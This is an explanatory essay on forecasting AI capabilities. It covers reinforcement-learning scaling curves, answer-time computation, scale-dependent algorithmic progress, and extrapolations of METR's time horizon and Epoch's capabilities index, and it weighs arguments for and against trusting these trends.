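Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 still scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, with 150.0 points to GPT-4.5's 137.6. A forecast based only on training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

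GPT-4.5 was consistent with the pretraining trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew trend lines through the scores of eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored on or above them. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than scaling up pretraining.

DeepSeek's models illustrate how reinforcement learning can improve a model with far less compute than pretraining uses. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as V3, an ordinary model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Under the Chinchilla formula, adding that much compute to pretraining would cut the reducible loss by less than one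 per cent. But R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, 6.6 points more than V3's 133.1. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. Some of R1's advantage comes from its longer answers and from other training stages, so the comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute quickly because they started with so little. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. For a model like R1-Zero, the first tenfold increase would add only about a third to total training compute, but a second would more than triple it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't keep growing much faster than total training compute, so the gains of 2024 and 2025 may not continue at the same rate.

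### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fitted this S-curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

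They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour). Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the second half of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results well up to 45,000. Both back-tests succeeded, but they cover only two- to threefold increases in compute.

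The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the formula. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5 per cent. A power law fitted to the same points gave 100 per cent, although the score was levelling off near 65 per cent. Leaving out the points below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74 per cent but did not change the S-curve's.

The fitted value of B for this run was 1.7, which gives:

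| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% |
| Half | 24% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 76% |
| Ten times | 98% |

Nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning happens within a hundredfold increase in compute. Pretraining is much more gradual, since each tenfold increase removes only about a third of the remaining reducible loss. So a developer can use a fitted reinforcement-learning curve to decide whether to continue a run, but a forecast over several years depends on how far the performance ceiling will move, and the formula treats it as fixed.

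Developers can raise the ceiling in several ways. In one set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Longer answers, larger batches and a bigger model also raised it. The bigger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that performed best at low compute had lower ceilings, so developers who compare methods only in short runs could choose the wrong one.

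Khatri's main test used problems from the same collection as the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model either on mathematics alone or on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted performance well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning.

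They also compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps the two were often almost indistinguishable, so a forecaster could not have used the early data to choose between them. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

A scaling law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning would be more useful, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) took a first step towards one in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more games also improved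 faster during reinforcement learning. The best split of compute between the two phases shifted as total compute grew, and for a 20-million-parameter model the share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent. A language model trained on mathematical text also improved faster during reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. These results suggest that pretraining laws are still useful as one part of a larger formula, which nobody has yet tested on a leading model.

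Such a formula may not exist for every task. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games and could not extrapolate their average game scores. They had more success with Elo ratings, which they calculated by having every pair of agents play the same levels and counting how often each one scored higher. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and this trend predicted results at up to 100 times the compute.

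In the game Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead wins about 80 per cent of its contests. Although ratings rose steadily with compute, they show only which agent is better, not what either can do. In Craftax, the other game, the best model size temporarily fell as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue from this that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

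### Computation at answering time

A model can use more computation on an answer by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making several attempts. Each extra token takes computation, so an answer 100 times longer takes at least 100 times as much. The 6ND estimate of training compute doesn't include this computation. A single model therefore has a range of scores, depending on how much computation its user allows.

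For repeated attempts, the relationship is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once. This helps only if somebody can recognize the correct answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof.

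A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't determine how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose two models both score 10 per cent. The first has a 10 per cent chance on every problem, while the second always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others. With 32 attempts per problem, the first reaches 97 per cent and the second stays at 10. Forecasting the benefit therefore requires the success rate on each problem, especially the hardest ones, whose rates are the most difficult to measure.

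Reinforcement learning changes these rates too. Cheng and colleagues found that it most often raised the score on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, it raised the single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the 1,024-attempt score from 34 to 51 per cent. A forecaster who adds the usual gain from reinforcement learning to the usual gain from repeated attempts may therefore count some of the improvement twice.

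Published laws for longer reasoning are less developed. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its general formula accurately extrapolated the error rate on competition mathematics as the chain of reasoning grew longer. That is evidence of a regular curve on one kind of problem, but the curve may not carry over to another model, since Ruan's team found that written reasoning helped stronger models far more than weaker ones.

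### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Effective compute expresses better methods as a multiple of training compute. Estimates of how fast that multiple grows range from 1.3-fold a year, which Cotra and Davidson expected, to Crox's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the growth of physical training compute at four- to fivefold a year. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.9 years at the lower estimate for methods and 2.7 years at the higher one.

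The two main studies of late 2025 measured algorithmic progress differently. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared how much compute successive models needed to reach the same capability. Their estimates of progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual inventions on small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that earlier work had estimated. They attributed most of the rest to inventions that help more at larger scale, above all the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM.

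An example shows why this is a problem for effective compute. Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that reducible loss falls with an exponent 25 per cent larger under the new method. To match the new method, the old one needs:

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | None |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²² | 3× |
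| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10× |
| 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 32× |

All four answers describe the same invention. A researcher using small models would find that it brought no progress, while a company training at 10²⁶ FLOP would find that it brought a great deal.

The gain also grows as models get larger, even without new ideas. If a developer increases compute 4.5-fold a year, the multiple in this example rises by a factor of about 1.46 a year. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, the factor would fall to 1.19. Cotra's approach and the Direct Approach project compute and algorithms as separate trends, so neither would account for the slower growth in this gain if spending slowed.

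Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because different methods can level off at different scores. If one method has a ceiling of 52 per cent and another has a ceiling of 61 per cent, no amount of compute will bring the first to 60 per cent. So the second method's advantage can't be expressed as a finite multiple of compute, although it can be expressed as a higher score.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizon by date

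A forecaster can avoid these problems by plotting results against release dates. The trend then includes the combined effect of more compute, better training and longer answers, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributed. But the trend doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed.

METR uses this approach for its time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks and records whether each AI system succeeds. It then fits an S-curve relating success to the logarithm of human working time, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If horizons double at regular intervals, their logarithms rise in a straight line over time.

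The slope depends heavily on where the line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Applying three of METR's doubling times to that figure gives these forecasts for a year later:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
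| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 92 hours |

The first forecast is about two and a half working days and the last is more than two working weeks. Starting the fit in 2024 captures the recent acceleration but leaves fewer models to fit, and people chose that starting point after seeing progress speed up. The longer series is less affected by a run of unusually good models but gives more weight to methods that developers no longer use.

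A result from early 2026 favours the faster trend. The 89-day line reaches 16 hours in mid-April 2026, and the 196-day line in early October. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR had also corrected its method that month, lowering recent values by up to a fifth. A starting value a fifth lower would delay the two dates by about one and two months respectively, so the result would still be far ahead of the slower line. However, this is only one model, and a few months are too short to show that the faster rate will last.

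METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, because too few tasks are that long. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The forecasts of 19, 37 and 92 hours for November 2026 are all above 16 hours, so METR can't use its current suite to determine which is closest.

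The tasks also come mainly from software work and have clear criteria for success. Much of an employee's work depends on colleagues, unwritten context and changing instructions, so a system with a 16-hour horizon may not be able to replace an employee for two days. A system that fails half the time may also be of little use where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Epoch's capabilities index

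The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids reliance on any one set of tasks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Fitting all of them together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores have a meaning, so a model with 150 points is not 15 per cent better than one with 130.

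Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. The two results are not fully independent evidence of acceleration, because both measures include a lot of programming.

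The rate before the break is less certain than the rate after it. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by only 1.4 points. The figure of 8 points a year therefore depends on models older than GPT-4, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Since the break, the trend has been fairly steady. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated the rate at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 per cent range of 13 to 18. A later fit to reasoning models gives 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, or about 16 a year.

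Epoch's table of scores allows a rough back-test of extrapolating a straight line. A line from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 rises 14.8 points a year. Extended to 9 June 2026, it gives 162.4, and Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. A line that starts instead from the full o1 model in December 2024 rises only 11.5 points a year and gives 159.6, an error equal to about two and a half months of progress. The test is slightly too easy because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, so a forecaster in August 2025 would have had somewhat different numbers.

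A forecast made before the break would have been much less accurate. Adding 8 points a year to GPT-4 Turbo's score gives about 145 for June 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, 14 months earlier.

### A steady index and a steep benchmark

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, moved very differently from Epoch's index in 2026. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the benchmark appeared in March. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test:

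| Model | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 62.7% |

The two records are compatible because an average can rise steadily while scores on individual tasks jump, as in the earlier example with five tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began rising steeply in 2026.

The index would not have forecast the benchmark well, though. In March every leading model scored close to zero, so there was no slope to extend. By July there were two data points. An S-curve through them predicts that a model scoring 167 on the index will score 94 per cent on the benchmark, about 32 percentage points more than Astra did. Part of the error could come from differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and part from how close the first score was to zero.

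The result also depended on the harness, the software around the model. With a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, 37 points higher. No forecast based on training compute or release date could have predicted this difference, because it came from the harness. A forecast of a benchmark score has to specify the harness as well as the budget for each answer.

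### Whether the trends deserve trust

*AI in 2030* argues for extrapolating from compute, on the grounds that compute drives progress and that the most important inventions, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, are ways of using more of it. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI examined investment, chips, data and electricity, and found no compelling reason why growth must stop before then. It expects further improvement to be fairly predictable on any task where models have begun to improve with scale.

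Epoch AI limits this claim to tasks that already show progress. It does not think compute can predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because benchmarks may leave out the hardest parts of human work and some weaknesses may need new algorithms. It also accepts that breakthroughs such as reasoning models are inherently hard to predict. Total spending on compute kept rising in 2025, as Epoch expected, but the compute used for a particular model was a poor guide to its ability, as GPT-5 illustrates.

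In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recommends basing forecasts about tasks AI can't yet do on how difficult those tasks are. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Anyone extrapolating from that list would have missed all three. He argues that people who picture the AI of 2035 as a better chatbot are making the same mistake, and so would underestimate its economic effects.

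Erdil's alternative, like biological anchors, uses the human brain as proof of what is possible. Developers can already match his estimates of the brain's processing speed and lifetime computation, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that the total compute needed to find one is between 10³⁰ FLOP, the most that developers may have used so far, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If the total compute used grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 per cent chance of success. He halves this to 10 per cent to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

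Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his replacement for it. The 2016 list shows that extrapolating trends in existing abilities misses new ones, but it doesn't show that reasoning from difficulty would have predicted them. The 20 per cent figure comes directly from the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and no data support that assumption over others. The approach may be more useful for judging the order in which AI will become able to do different tasks. Erdil expects scientific reasoning to come before physical skills, because evolution has had much longer to improve the brain's methods for perception and movement than its methods for reasoning.

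Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating any of these trends as laws. In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), they argue that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, while users care about what it can do, and that no known regularity guarantees new abilities will keep appearing. They also noted that developers had commercial reasons to make models smaller, an observation that fits GPT-5 well. Progress on Epoch's index has nonetheless continued for more than two years since they wrote, so the trend has so far been usable without a law behind it.

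AI's own contribution to research is a new source of change. According to Globaia, METR published an assessment on 5 November 2026 estimating that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and includes unreleased models. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal, and outsiders can't yet check the estimate against a long series of released models.

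These possibilities lead to quite different forecasts even one year ahead. If Epoch's index keeps rising by 14 to 16 points a year from Astra's 167, the best model of September 2027 will score 181 to 183. If the rate returns to the 8 points a year seen before April 2024, the score will be 175. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the score will be 197. The index has had one clear break in less than five years of data, so the chance of another within a year is probably too large to ignore, but one break is too few to estimate that chance with any precision.
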